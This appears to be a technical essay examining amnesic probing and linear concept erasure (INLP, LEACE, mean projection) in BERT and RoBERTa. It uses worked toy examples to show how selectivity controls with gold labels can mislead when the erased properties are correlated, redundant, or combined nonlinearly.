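With a frozen head, SAL lowers accuracy by almost three points and LEACE barely lowers it. After retraining, both match the intact model, even though nobody gave the head any information about gender. The retrained scores are averages of three runs with standard errors of more than a point, so the small differences between them are not meaningful. The 3.12-point recovery after SAL, however, is nearly three times its standard error. If the experimenters had attached gold labels for gender before retraining, they would probably have seen the same recovery and could easily have attributed it to the labels.

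### An unused property that passes every test

We can construct a case in which the original head does not use the property and the control still succeeds. Let *a* be the number of the subject and *b* the number of the noun just before the blank, with +1 for singular and −1 for plural. Singular and plural are equally common for both, and the correlation between *a* and *b* is 0.9, so they agree in 95% of sentences. The representation is *h* = (*a*, *b*), and the task is to choose the verb form, which depends only on *a*. The frozen head outputs "locks" if *a* is positive and "lock" if it is negative. It is always right, and changing *b* while holding *a* fixed never changes its output.

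Now we erase *b*. The covariance of the representation with *b* is 0.9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, so a linear eraser must delete the direction (0.9, 1). The only information left is then the combination

*t* = *a* − 0.9*b*

which has zero covariance with *b*. The eraser can write *t* wherever it likes. The first of our two erasers puts it on the first axis and outputs (*t*, 0). The second puts it on the second axis. To be a projection with the right kernel, it has to rescale *t* and outputs (0, −*t*/0.9).

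| Subject (*a*) | Nearest noun (*b*) | Share of sentences | First eraser | Second eraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 47.5% | (0.1, 0) | (0, −0.11) |
| Singular | Plural | 2.5% | (1.9, 0) | (0, −2.11) |
| Plural | Singular | 2.5% | (−1.9, 0) | (0, 2.11) |
| Plural | Plural | 47.5% | (−0.1, 0) | (0, 0.11) |

The sign of *t* always matches the sign of *a*, so the frozen head stays 100% accurate with the first eraser. With the second, the head's input is zero in every sentence, so its accuracy falls to chance, 50%.

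If we retrain the head without gold labels for *b*, its accuracy is 100% in both cases, because a new head can read *t* from either axis. Attaching the labels therefore can't raise the accuracy. Under squared loss, which has a unique minimum here, the two retrained heads also produce the same four outputs (0.1, 1.9, −1.9 and −0.1), as the theorem requires. Logistic loss would have no minimum at finite weights, because the classes are perfectly separable and larger weights always improve the fit, but both heads would still classify every sentence correctly.

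The second eraser passes all four tests that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues list. A probe can read *b* from the original representation. Erasing *b* lowers the frozen head's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Removing a uniformly random direction by perpendicular projection leaves a higher average accuracy, 75%. Finally, adding the gold labels and retraining brings accuracy back to 100%. Someone who followed the procedure would wrongly conclude that the head uses the number of the nearest noun.

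This eraser is contrived. LEACE would output exactly (*t*, 0) and mean projection about (0.55*t*, −0.50*t*), so with either one the frozen head would stay at 100% and the experimenter would correctly find no drop. But the restored score is 100% for all three erasers. The control is meant to detect edits that do more than remove the property, and here it does not distinguish the eraser that made *a* unreadable to the head from the two that left it readable.

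The head's own coordinate predicts *b* with 95% accuracy, but this is not enough to show that the head uses *b* in the causal sense. *LEACE* describes the idea of a model using a concept as often vague, but gives a necessary condition, that the model's outputs have significant mutual information with the concept. The head easily meets this condition, since its output carries 0.71 of the one bit of information in *b*. If the condition were also sufficient, any head that responded to something correlated with *b* would count as using *b*. The dependence claim would then be about association, and there would be no reason to intervene on the model.

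Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiment with a stripped-down head is a real example of a large recovery that had little to do with the erased property. After mean projection removed coarse part of speech in the unmasked setting, adding gold labels raised this head's accuracy from 0.19% to 96.80%. They take the head's improvement with gold labels to show that the missing property was at least partly responsible for the drop. But BERT's full head was still right 86.87% of the time after the same removal, without gold labels, so most of the rise came from repairing the stripped-down head.

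### What a new head can find in an erased vector

Retraining without labels would show how much of the recovery comes from the labels, but not how well a head can do without the property, because the new head may use information about the property that the eraser left behind.

In the example, *t* has zero covariance with *b*, so both erasers achieve linear guardedness, but the sign of *t* still matches *b* in 95% of sentences. When the subject is singular, *t* determines *b* exactly, because *t* is 0.1 if the nearest noun is singular and 1.9 if it is plural.

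In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in chest X-rays, where chest tubes are strongly associated with collapsed lungs. After they used LEACE to erase information about the tube, they could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They also proved that linear erasers of this kind can't avoid the problem. If a binary property is associated with a binary task, no representation can keep any linear signal about the task and also achieve linear guardedness for the property both overall and within each task label.

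A head that chooses among many words can still reveal the erased property. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that when both the property and the task have two values, the head's choices cannot reveal the property, at least for a simplified family of heads that express only two levels of confidence. The result fails with more than two choices because, although each score is a linear function of the erased vector, picking the highest score divides the space into regions that can correspond to the property's values.

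In our example, *t* takes the values −1.9, −0.1, 0.1 and 1.9, and the nearest noun alternates between singular and plural as *t* increases. A linear head choosing among four words could assign a different word to each value, so its choice would always reveal *b*. BERT's head chooses among about 30,000 words. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell note that earlier work, including the original amnesic probing paper, had implicitly assumed that a linear head could not recover erased information in this way. A retrained head that does well without gold labels may therefore have either recovered the property or succeeded without it.

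### What labels add to an intact model

Elazar and colleagues found a gain of 3 to 4 points even with intact vectors, so labels and retraining can improve a model that has lost nothing. This also complicates the comparison between the restored score and the original one. They mention the gain in a footnote to the unmasked experiments and don't break it down by property.

By this estimate, an undamaged model under the same conditions would score roughly 97% to 98% in the unmasked setting, compared with 94.12% for the original BERT. The restored score for coarse part of speech, 97.26%, still looks like a full recovery. The restored score for fine part of speech, 92.68%, is only 1.44 points below the original but 4 to 5 points below an undamaged model with labels. If we compared restored scores with the original model's, an eraser could destroy several points' worth of unrelated information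 and still appear to pass.

In the masked setting, the gain for an intact model should be larger, at least for coarse part of speech. The erased vector is a linear function of the intact one, so a linear head given the intact vector can do anything that one given the erased vector can. When both also get the labels, the best achievable loss with intact vectors is therefore at least as low as with erased ones. Accuracy should behave similarly, though the argument does not strictly guarantee it. Erased vectors with coarse labels gave 66.49% accuracy, so intact vectors with the same labels should give at least about that much, a gain of at least about 9.51 points.

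The footnote's 3 to 4 points combine the effect of the labels with the effect of retraining on the treebank text. The results for phrase boundaries suggest that, in the unmasked setting, most of the gain comes from retraining. Accuracy did not fall when phrase beginnings were erased from unmasked representations (it went from 94.00% to 94.21%), and knowing whether a visible word begins a phrase can hardly help a model to name it. Yet with labels and retraining, accuracy rose to 96.96%. Retraining would also explain why Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, after mean projection, restored nearly the same accuracy with each set of labels: 96.75% with 41 dependency labels, 96.81% with 45 fine part-of-speech tags and 96.80% with 12 coarse ones. If the labels had caused the gain over 94.12%, the more detailed ones should have helped more, unless accuracy near 97% leaves too little room for a difference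 to appear.

Labels seem to matter more when BERT can't see the word. In the masked setting, restoring phrase beginnings raised the score 3.26 points above the original, and restoring coarse part of speech raised it 9.51 points. If retraining contributes about 3 points in both cases, the coarse labels account for roughly 6 points, through information BERT's own head never had. This is a rough estimate, because the two properties come from different collections of text and a phrase boundary may itself help a little in guessing a hidden word. To separate the effect of the labels from that of retraining properly, Elazar and colleagues would also have needed to retrain the intact model without labels, and they don't report doing so.

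## Can performance return even if the model never used the property?

Elazar and colleagues obtained high scores after restoring the gold labels for two properties whose erasure had barely reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy. The properties are whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one. Probes find both in BERT's vectors with 83% to 86% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The table shows the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly at each stage.

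| Property | Setting | Intact | Random | Amnesic | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase beginning | Unmasked | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | Unmasked | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |
| Phrase beginning | Masked | 57.71 | 57.46 | 56.89 | 60.97 |
| Phrase end | Masked | 57.71 | 57.27 | 56.19 | 60.80 |

In the unmasked setting, accuracy rose slightly after phrase boundaries were erased. BERT's probabilities for the whole vocabulary hardly changed either, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01, the same as after random removal. Yet the restored scores are close to 97%, higher than the 96.06% for named entities, where erasure had lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Someone who saw only the restored scores could not tell which erasure had reduced accuracy. Elazar and colleagues avoid this problem by checking for a drop first. Finding none, they conclude that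 BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this point in the network, and suggest that it may process them in earlier layers.

The masked result for phrase ends is harder to interpret. Erasure lowers the score by 1.52 points, random removal lowers it by 0.44, and restoring the gold labels raises it to 3.09 points above its original level. This result passes all four tests in the procedure that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe, because none sets a minimum size for the drop. The recovery adds little evidence that the model used this information, because gold labels and retraining also improve an undamaged model. Any evidence comes from the gap of about one point between targeted and random removal.

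A large drop followed by a large recovery would look more convincing, but a model that ignores the property can produce that too.

### A property that goes along with what the model uses

Let *a* again be the number of the subject ("boy"), and let *z* be the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"). Both have the same values and frequencies as in the earlier example, so they agree in 95% of sentences. The representation now has 768 coordinates. The first holds *a*, and the rest hold information unrelated to the number of either noun, so no coordinate holds *z*.

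The head outputs "locks" if the first coordinate is positive and "lock" if it is negative, so it is always right. If we change "keys" to "key" and leave "boy" alone, the representation stays the same, and so does the output. The head does not use *z*, but the amnesic procedure gives these results:

1. A probe predicts *z* with 95% accuracy by reading the first coordinate.
2. The representation covaries with *z* only along the first coordinate, so a linear eraser has to delete that coordinate to achieve guardedness. The head then receives zero in every sentence, gives the same answer each time, and falls from 100% to 50%.
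3. Deleting one random direction out of 768 typically shifts the first coordinate by about 0.04, if the other coordinates vary as much as the first. This is far too little to turn 1 into a negative number, so accuracy stays at 100%.
4. A retrained head that receives the gold value of *z* can copy it, which gives the right verb form in 95% of sentences.

Unlike the earlier example of an unused property, this one does not need a contrived eraser. LEACE and mean projection both set the first coordinate to zero. Retraining a head without the labels for comparison would not help either. That head would stay at 50%, so the gold labels do account for all 45 recovered points.

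Accuracy recovers only to 95% in this example, but recovery can also be complete. Suppose the model gets the subject's number wrong in 5% of sentences, independently of the nearest noun, so the original head is right 95% of the time. Erasure still lowers its accuracy to 50%, and the gold labels still raise it to 95%, its original level.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the two controls together are evidence that a drop comes from losing the target information rather than from some other effect of the edit. But in this example, the drop comes from losing the subject's number, and the gold labels for the nearest noun happen to be a good substitute for it.

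We can calculate how good a substitute they are. For two balanced properties with values of +1 and −1, the correlation *ρ* is the share of cases in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree. If the erased vector contains nothing useful and *ρ* is positive, the best a new head can do is copy the label:

restored accuracy = P(*z* = *a*) = (1 + *ρ*)/2

If *ρ* is negative, the head can reverse the label, and |*ρ*| takes the place of *ρ*.

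| Agreement between *z* and *a* | *ρ* | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 50% | 95% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 50% | 99% |

The drop is the same in every row, because a guarding eraser must remove even a small covariance and can do so here only by deleting *a*. The restored score varies because it measures how often neighbouring nouns in the sentences agree in number. The head is the same in all five rows and never uses *z*.

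He et al. derive a similar formula for a privacy problem. Someone who knows only a patient's diagnosis can guess a sensitive attribute associated with it. They show that the best possible ranking score for such guesses is 1/2 + |*β*|/2, where *β* is the difference in how common the diagnosis is among people with and without the attribute. They call this imputation because it requires no access to the representation. The recovery in our example is also imputation, because the new head infers the subject's number from the label for the other noun.

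### Why a probe leans on the wrong features

In that example, the probe had to rely on *a* because the representation contained nothing else about *z*. But a probe can rely on the task's features even when the property has features of its own that predict it perfectly, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

The proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which keep the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, as the support vector machines in INLP do. Classifiers trained with logistic loss approach the same boundary if the data are separable and training runs long enough.

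Kumar and colleagues start with the best boundary that uses only the property's own features and look at the examples closest to it. If the task features also separate the property's values among these examples, the max-margin probe will give the task features some weight (Lemma 3.1). This is because tilting the boundary slightly towards the task features moves it away from the closest examples. It may move nearer to other examples, but those are far enough away that a slight tilt doesn't reduce the margin.

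Suppose that a representation has two coordinates, *m* for the subject's number and *p* for the nearest noun's number, and that *p* is larger when the two nouns differ in number. The probe has to predict the nearest noun's number.

| Subject | Nearest noun | Original (*m*, *p*) | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Plural | Plural | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
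| Plural | Singular | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Singular | Plural | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The sign of *p* classifies all four points correctly, but a boundary based on *p* alone passes within a distance of 1 of the first two. The diagonal boundary *m* + *p* = 0 also classifies every point correctly, and it is √2 (about 1.41) away from each. The max-margin probe therefore uses the diagonal, which gives both coordinates equal weight, although *m* adds nothing to its accuracy.

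INLP then removes the direction the probe used, which changes (*m*, *p*) to ((*m* − *p*)/2, (*p* − *m*)/2). Kumar and colleagues call this mixing, and it is the first part of their Theorem 3.2. Before the erasure, a frozen head that reads only the first coordinate received 1 for every singular subject. Now it receives 0 if the nearest noun is singular and 2 if the nearest noun is plural. The head therefore responds to the nearest noun, which it did not respond to before, although its weights have not changed.

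If the nouns agree in 95% of sentences, a new probe can still get 52.5% right (the 5% where the nouns disagree and half of the rest). This is more than one point above chance, so INLP continues under Elazar and colleagues' stopping rule. The second round moves every point to the origin, and the head's accuracy falls to 50%. Gold labels for the nearest noun then bring accuracy back to 95%, as they did when the representation held no separate information about that noun.

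Theorem 3.2 also covers the extreme case in which the probe gives no weight to the property's own features. INLP then damages the task features and leaves the property untouched, though Kumar and colleagues consider this very unlikely. Later rounds cannot repair the damage because a projection has no inverse. Each round also shortens the vectors further, unless its direction is a combination of earlier ones, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

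The theorem assumes that the representation keeps task features and property features in separate coordinates. This assumption favours the probe, and real representations probably don't separate the features so cleanly. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) describes the same problem: when a property and a task are correlated, classifiers trained to predict the property also use the task's part of the representation.

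### Erasing a property from models that ignore it

To test this in practice, Kumar and colleagues needed models that did not use the property. They trained each model on examples that all had the same value of the property, so the property could not help with the task. For instance, they trained a model to detect contradictions between two sentences using only pairs whose second sentence had no negation word such as "no" or "never".

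They then froze the whole model and ran INLP on data in which the property and the task label agreed in a chosen share of examples, *κ* (the agreement rate from our earlier table). At *κ* = 0.5 the two are unrelated, and at *κ* = 1 they always agree. For the three real datasets they used RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, and for the synthetic one they summed word vectors.

| Data | Task | Erased property | Frozen head's accuracy after INLP |
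|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words | Chance for every *κ* above 0.5 |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% for every *κ* above 0.5 |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred from wording and location | Below 60% for every *κ* above 0.5 |
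| Synthetic sentences | Is there a number word, such as "fifteen"? | Sentence length | 50% for every *κ* |

An eraser that removed only the property should have left all these models unharmed. On the real data, the runs at *κ* = 0.5 are a control, with as many projections as the other runs but no correlation. Those models did not collapse, so the damage at higher values of *κ* came from the correlation, not the number of directions removed. On the synthetic data, accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger, but it fell to 50% even without one, so excessive removal must explain part of that result.

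Elazar and colleagues would have stopped INLP once a probe could no longer beat the majority guess, whereas these experiments ran it for around twenty rounds. But even with that stopping rule, INLP can remove task features if they predict the property. Before any erasure, probes for negation and for sentence length scored about 50% at *κ* = 0.5, which suggests that the models did not encode these properties. On more correlated data, the probes' accuracy rose with *κ* because they could use the task features instead. INLP has to remove those features before the probe falls to chance.

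Stopping INLP earlier, when task accuracy first drops, can also leave the model more sensitive to the property than it was before. In the synthetic data, Kumar and colleagues could change a sentence's length by adding or removing a filler word, so they could measure the model's response to length directly. At *κ* = 0.8, accuracy first fell in the seventh round. By then, changing the length shifted the model's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

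They conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly report that these models use the property. They base this on the drop in accuracy alone and do not test whether the selectivity control, which supplies gold labels, would have caught the error. It probably would not have, because a head that copies the gold label is right in a share *κ* of the examples. On the synthetic data at *κ* = 0.9, accuracy would therefore fall to 50% after removal and return to at least 90% with gold labels.

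In a further experiment, Kumar and colleagues retrained the head after each round without restoring the gold labels. Accuracy still fell by more than 20% on all three datasets they report when *κ* was above 0.8. Retraining alone had repaired BERT's profession classifier after gender erasure, but here the erasure had destroyed information that a new head could not recover.

The first of Canby and colleagues' two objections to this criticism is that it shows what a model can be fine-tuned to use after an erasure, whereas causal probing is meant to find what an existing model already uses. This is a fair description of the retraining experiment, but the head stayed frozen in the main experiments. A weaker version of the objection applies to those, because Kumar and colleagues had fine-tuned each model for a single task, and a BERT that has only learned to predict words may arrange its features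 differently.

Their second objection is that the criticism covers only linear removal. Their measurements suggest that methods that change a property's value are more reliable. This defends causal probing in general, but not amnesic probing, which depends on linear removal. The first objection also counts against the selectivity control, because the control's restored score shows what a new head can learn to do.

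### Later work on correlated properties

Complete removal may be the wrong goal. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language with only two verb forms in use, "goes" (70% of the time) and "walk" (30%). One coordinate of the representation holds the verb's number and the other holds its lemma (whether it is a form of "go" or "walk"). Deleting the number coordinate does not erase number, because "go" is always singular and "walk" is always plural. The lemma alone carries all 0.88 bits of information about number, so an eraser that removes every trace of number must delete the lemma too.

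Guerner and colleagues respond by measuring erasure as if the two coordinates varied independently. Applying the selectivity control to their example instead hides the problem completely. After an eraser deletes both coordinates, a frozen head always gives the same answer, so it is right at most 70% of the time. A retrained head that receives the gold number can always be right by answering "goes" for singular and "walk" for plural.

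Holstege and colleagues recently found this kind of damage in large Llama models. They erased a score for how stereotypically male a profession is from the last layer, and checked whether the frozen models still responded to factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". In the intact Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.02. After erasure with LEACE the factor was 7.68, and with SAL it was 3.50. Erasing the stereotype had also removed much of the model's response to factual gender, a different but related property.

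An experiment by He and colleagues on chest X-rays shows how gold labels could repair this kind of damage. About 88% of the images with a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The researchers trained linear classifiers to detect collapsed lungs and measured how often each classifier ranked an image with the condition above an image without it. The score was 0.907 on the original representations and 0.731 after LEACE erased information about the tube. When they erased only the tube information that remained among patients with the same diagnosis, the score was 0.865. Most of the loss therefore came from the association between tubes and collapsed lungs.

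This happens because linear guardedness forces a linear classifier's average score to be the same for patients with and without tubes, even though patients with tubes have the condition far more often. In He and colleagues' simplified model, the classifier does this by lowering the score of every patient with a tube relative to the others. They did not test restoring a gold label for the tube, but in the simplified model it would let a retrained linear head fully reverse this shift, whether or not the original classifier had used the tube.

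Nonlinear erasers face the same difficulty. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) propose an eraser that moves each representation only in directions in which similar natural representations vary. They used it to erase each of 40 facial attributes from representations of photographs, and measured the damage to five others. When the target was "male", for example, one of the most closely related attributes was "wearing lipstick", with an absolute correlation of about 0.80.

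Under the stricter of two limits on this damage, their best method could erase 39 of the 40 attributes when the other five were the least correlated ones, but only 19 when they were the most correlated. Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear eraser, could erase 15 and 2, respectively. Avitan and colleagues also point out that researchers usually do not know which other concepts an erasure might damage, and their own measurements cover only the attributes they chose to check.

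### What a recovery does rule out

The selectivity control can still detect when an eraser removes the wrong information. In the example with 768 coordinates, restoring labels for a property that agrees with the subject's number in only 60% of sentences raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. An experimenter who expected a return to 100% would see that the eraser had removed something else. A full recovery rules out large losses of information that the task needs and the labels cannot replace.

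BERT lost about a third of its accuracy on visible words when coarse part of speech was erased. That drop doesn't show whether the erasure also destroyed much of the information about which word was there. The retrained head recovered fully, and twelve labels alone would let it give only twelve different answers, one for each tag. The erased vectors must therefore still have distinguished most words from others with the same tag.

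The control does much less to rule out the loss of features for which the label is a good substitute. For example, after the same erasure in the masked setting, BERT rarely predicts conjunctions correctly. It might have a general feature for conjunctions, as the usual interpretation suggests, or it might have separate features for contexts that call for "and", "or" and "but", with nothing in common.

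In the second case, the average vector for conjunctions would still differ from the average for other words, mainly because of the feature for "and", the most common conjunction. An eraser for part of speech would remove much of that feature, and BERT would stop predicting "and". Given the gold label "conjunction", a retrained head could learn to guess "and" again. Accuracy would fall and recover in both cases, so we cannot tell from the restored score whether BERT represents conjunctions as a class.

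## If performance does not fall or does not return, was the property unused?

A model can use a property in every sentence and still fail the amnesic tests. Accuracy may not fall because the eraser left the property in a form that the model can still use, or it may not return with the gold labels because the eraser also destroyed other information.

### When gold labels restore too little

In Elazar and colleagues' results, performance most clearly fails to recover for dependency labels, which name each word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on. For example, in "the boy with the keys locks the door", "boy" is the subject of "locks". There are 41 such labels. The table shows the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly at each stage.

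| Setting | Directions removed | Intact | Random | Amnesic | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Masked | 820 | 56.98 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 20.46 |

In the masked setting, 20 rounds of INLP removed 41 directions each, for a total of 820. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so these directions must overlap. 820 random directions almost certainly span the whole space, so removing them turns every vector into zeros. The head then gives the same answer for every blank, and that answer is presumably right 4.67% of the time. Targeted erasure gives the same accuracy and the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model (7.77), so it probably also left almost nothing. Elazar and colleagues note that this erasure removed all the information.

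The retrained head therefore had little information except the labels. A head given only 41 labels can produce at most 41 different answers, such as "the" for every determiner. The retrained head's score of 20.46% is probably close to what the labels alone would allow, so it is weak evidence about whether BERT used dependency relations.

In the unmasked setting, the words and labels come from the same collection of texts, so the labels alone should again give about 20% accuracy. The remaining 53 points or so must come from the erased vectors, which still had at least 30 dimensions. BERT's own head predicted only 7.05% of the words correctly from these vectors. Much of the information about the visible word had survived, but in a form that only a new head could use.

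Elazar and colleagues conclude that the eraser must have removed unrelated features along with the dependency labels, partly because it deleted so many directions. They still count dependency information among the properties that matter for word prediction, but their evidence for that is weak. In the unmasked setting, random removal lowers performance by 81.81 points, 94% of the 87.07-point drop from targeted erasure. In the masked setting, the two drops are equal. The choice of eraser also affects how well performance recovers. In all three cases that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared, gold labels restored performance better after mean projection or LEACE than after INLP.

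A property that always matters can fail this control. For example, suppose a head predicts one of four equally common words: "locks", "lock", "opens" and "open". One coordinate of the representation holds the subject's number and another holds the action (locking or opening), and the two are independent. The head uses both coordinates and is always right.

| Erased | Frozen head | Retrained with gold number | Retrained with gold number and action |
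|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Number and action | 25% | 50% | 100% |

If an eraser meant to remove number deletes both coordinates, the frozen head always gives the same answer and is right 25% of the time. A new head given the gold label for number can rule out two of the four words, but it has to guess between the other two, so it is right only 50% of the time. Yet changing the subject's number would have changed the original head's answer in every sentence.

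If an eraser destroys *k* other independent, balanced binary features that the task needs, the gold label for number restores accuracy to only 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, or 12.5% with three such features. The shortfall depends on what else the eraser destroyed, so it cannot show that the head ignored number.

### Labels that a linear head cannot combine

Recovery can fail even when the labels contain everything the task needs. In the retrained head, a label adds a fixed amount to each answer's score regardless of the rest of the sentence, so it can't replace a feature that earlier, nonlinear layers computed by combining two properties.

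For example, "I have some brown sugar" entails "I have some sugar". Negation reverses the direction, so "I do not have any sugar" entails "I do not have any brown sugar". Logicians call contexts like "I have some ..." upward monotone and those like "I do not have any ..." downward monotone.

| Context | Second sentence uses a word that is | Does the first sentence entail the second? |
|---|---|---|
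| Upward | More general | Yes |
| Upward | More specific | No |
| Downward | More general | No |
| Downward | More specific | Yes |

Suppose a model's layers work out the answer and store it in one coordinate, and an eraser deletes that coordinate. We then give a new linear head the gold labels for the context and for the relation between the words. Together they determine the answer, but the head can only add a number for the context (*u* or *d*) to a number for the relation (*g* or *s*) and answer "yes" if the total is positive. To be right in all four cases, it would need

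*u* + *g* > 0 and *d* + *s* > 0, but *u* + *s* < 0 and *d* + *g* < 0.

Adding the two inequalities on the left shows that *u* + *d* + *g* + *s* is positive, but adding the two on the right shows that the same sum is negative. No numbers satisfy all four inequalities, so the head can get at most three of the four cases right. If the cases are equally common, its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. A head with a hidden layer could combine the labels and recover completely.

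### Erasing the answer itself

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) used this kind of entailment to test amnesic probing on a task where they knew which properties should matter. In their dataset, NLI-XY, the correct answer depends only on the context's monotonicity and the relation between the two words. They tested five versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each trained to judge entailment on either MNLI or SNLI, two general collections of sentence pairs. Some were also trained on HELP, a smaller collection that focuses on monotonicity.

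The experiment used INLP to erase four things from the vector that enters the classification head: the word relation, the monotonicity, the combination of the two, and the entailment label. The table shows the change in the frozen head's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before | Relation | Monotonicity | Both | Entailment label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP | 79.8 | +0.06 | −0.09 | +0.32 | −1.57 |
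| RoBERTa, MNLI, fine-tuned twice | 80.0–80.2 | +0.11 | 0 | −1.67 | −16.53 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 57.2–57.4 | +8.99 | −0.43 | −2.27 | +0.10 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 45.5–46.0 | +0.28 | −2.35 | +13.68 | 0 |
| BERT, SNLI | 49.0–50.7 | +1.05 | −6.25 | +7.45 | 0 |

RoBERTa with MNLI and HELP never lost more than 1.57 points when the relation, monotonicity or the entailment label was erased. A model that judges entailment well should do much worse without the relation and monotonicity, which determine the answer, and worse still without the label itself. The erasures did reduce the accuracy of its probes, from 80.58% to 40.23% for the relation, from 87.65% to 41.43% for monotonicity, and from 78.05% to 40.56% for the entailment label.

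The exceptions are hard to interpret. The RoBERTa model fine-tuned twice lost 16.53 points when INLP erased the entailment label, as one would expect. BERT with SNLI lost 6.25 points when monotonicity was removed, but it had been right only about half the time before the removal. In three cases, accuracy rose by 7 to 14 points.

The largest of these rises may have occurred because the erasure left BERT giving the same answer every time. After INLP erased both features, BERT with SNLI and HELP was right 59.44% of the time. The probe for the entailment label on the first RoBERTa model ended at 40.56%, and the two figures add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if BERT always gave the more common answer and the probe always gave the rarer one. In that case, BERT's accuracy rose only because it had previously done worse than it would have by always giving the more common answer.

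The two zeros for BERT in the last column arose because INLP found nothing to erase. Probes for the entailment label scored only 47.05% and 42.44% on these models before the erasure, and their scores hardly changed afterwards.

Rozanova and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models solved the task with shortcuts unrelated to the two features, since the models that did well also encoded both features clearly. Later evidence supports this view for the word relation. In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) changed the sentences instead of the vectors. In one example, they replaced "pc" and "machine" with "tree" and "fruit tree", which changes the correct answer from entailment to non-entailment. RoBERTa with MNLI and HELP changed its prediction 75.4% of the time when a new pair of words changed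 the correct answer, and 27.6% of the time when the correct answer stayed the same. The model therefore responds to the relation between the words, even though erasing that relation had changed its accuracy by only 0.06 points.

### Why the answer survived

Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too little. For a property with two or three values, INLP deletes only a few directions in each round, but RoBERTa's vectors have 1,024 dimensions and may store the same information many times. The information control doesn't help here, because deleting a few random directions from vectors this large has no effect.

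The result for the entailment label is even stranger, because the frozen head is itself a classifier for that label. After the erasure, the head was still right 78.22% of the time on vectors from which a linear probe got 40.56%. If the head were a linear classifier with two answers, the erasure was meant to prevent it from predicting the label. Either INLP's probes missed some remaining linear information, or the head can use information that a linear probe can't.

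Rozanova and colleagues ruled out the second possibility because the classifier's final layer is linear. But the code in a Hugging Face forum thread, *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*, shows that RoBERTa's standard classification head has a nonlinear (tanh) hidden layer before the final layer. If they edited the vector before this hidden layer, as their description suggests, the head could have recomputed the answer.

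To see how, suppose that one coordinate holds the context's monotonicity and another holds the word relation. If the four cases in the entailment table are equally common, neither coordinate alone helps predict the answer, so a linear eraser for the answer leaves both in place. The hidden layer can then combine them. This doesn't explain why accuracy also survived when INLP erased the two features together. In that case, the vectors must have also held the features in a nonlinear form, or INLP must have left some linear information behind.

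### Keeping only the probe's directions

Rozanova and colleagues then tried the opposite edit, which they call mnestic probing (from the Greek for memory). Amnesic probing deletes the directions that INLP finds, whereas mnestic probing keeps those directions and deletes everything else. If *P* is the projection that INLP builds, the two methods feed the frozen head these vectors:

amnesic: *Ph*

mnestic: (*I* − *P*)*h* = *h* − *Ph*

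The mnestic vector starts almost empty and comes to resemble the original as each round of INLP finds more directions. The researchers measure the head's accuracy after every round to see how quickly it rises.

Mnestic probing can reveal use that amnesic probing misses, because it tests whether the directions are sufficient for the head to answer correctly, not whether the head needs them. If a vector stores the answer in many directions, deleting a few changes little, but keeping only a few may be enough.

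When Rozanova and colleagues kept the directions for the entailment label, or for the combination of word relation and monotonicity, accuracy rose at once and much faster than with random directions. It rose nearly as steeply for the word relation alone. For monotonicity alone, accuracy did not rise much faster than with random directions, so they did not conclude that the head depended on monotonicity.

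Random directions, however, are an unreliable baseline. With as few as three of them, the head sometimes matched its original accuracy and sometimes did far worse, so Rozanova and colleagues recommend comparing against many random selections of the same size. Accuracy also tends to rise as the vector regains more of its original content, so the final score means little by itself.

Mnestic probing can also make a correlated property look like one that the head uses. In the earlier example with 768 coordinates, the head uses only the subject's number, and a probe for the number of the nearest noun must rely on the same coordinate. If we keep that coordinate and delete the other 767, the head still makes the right prediction every time. Someone might conclude that the nearest noun's number is enough for the task, although the head never uses it. Rozanova and colleagues acknowledge that the directions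 may include correlated features.

### Redundant copies

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes how an edit can miss a duplicated property. If a vector holds two identical copies of the property, a probe may learn to use one while the model uses the other. An edit based on the probe would then have no effect on the model's output.

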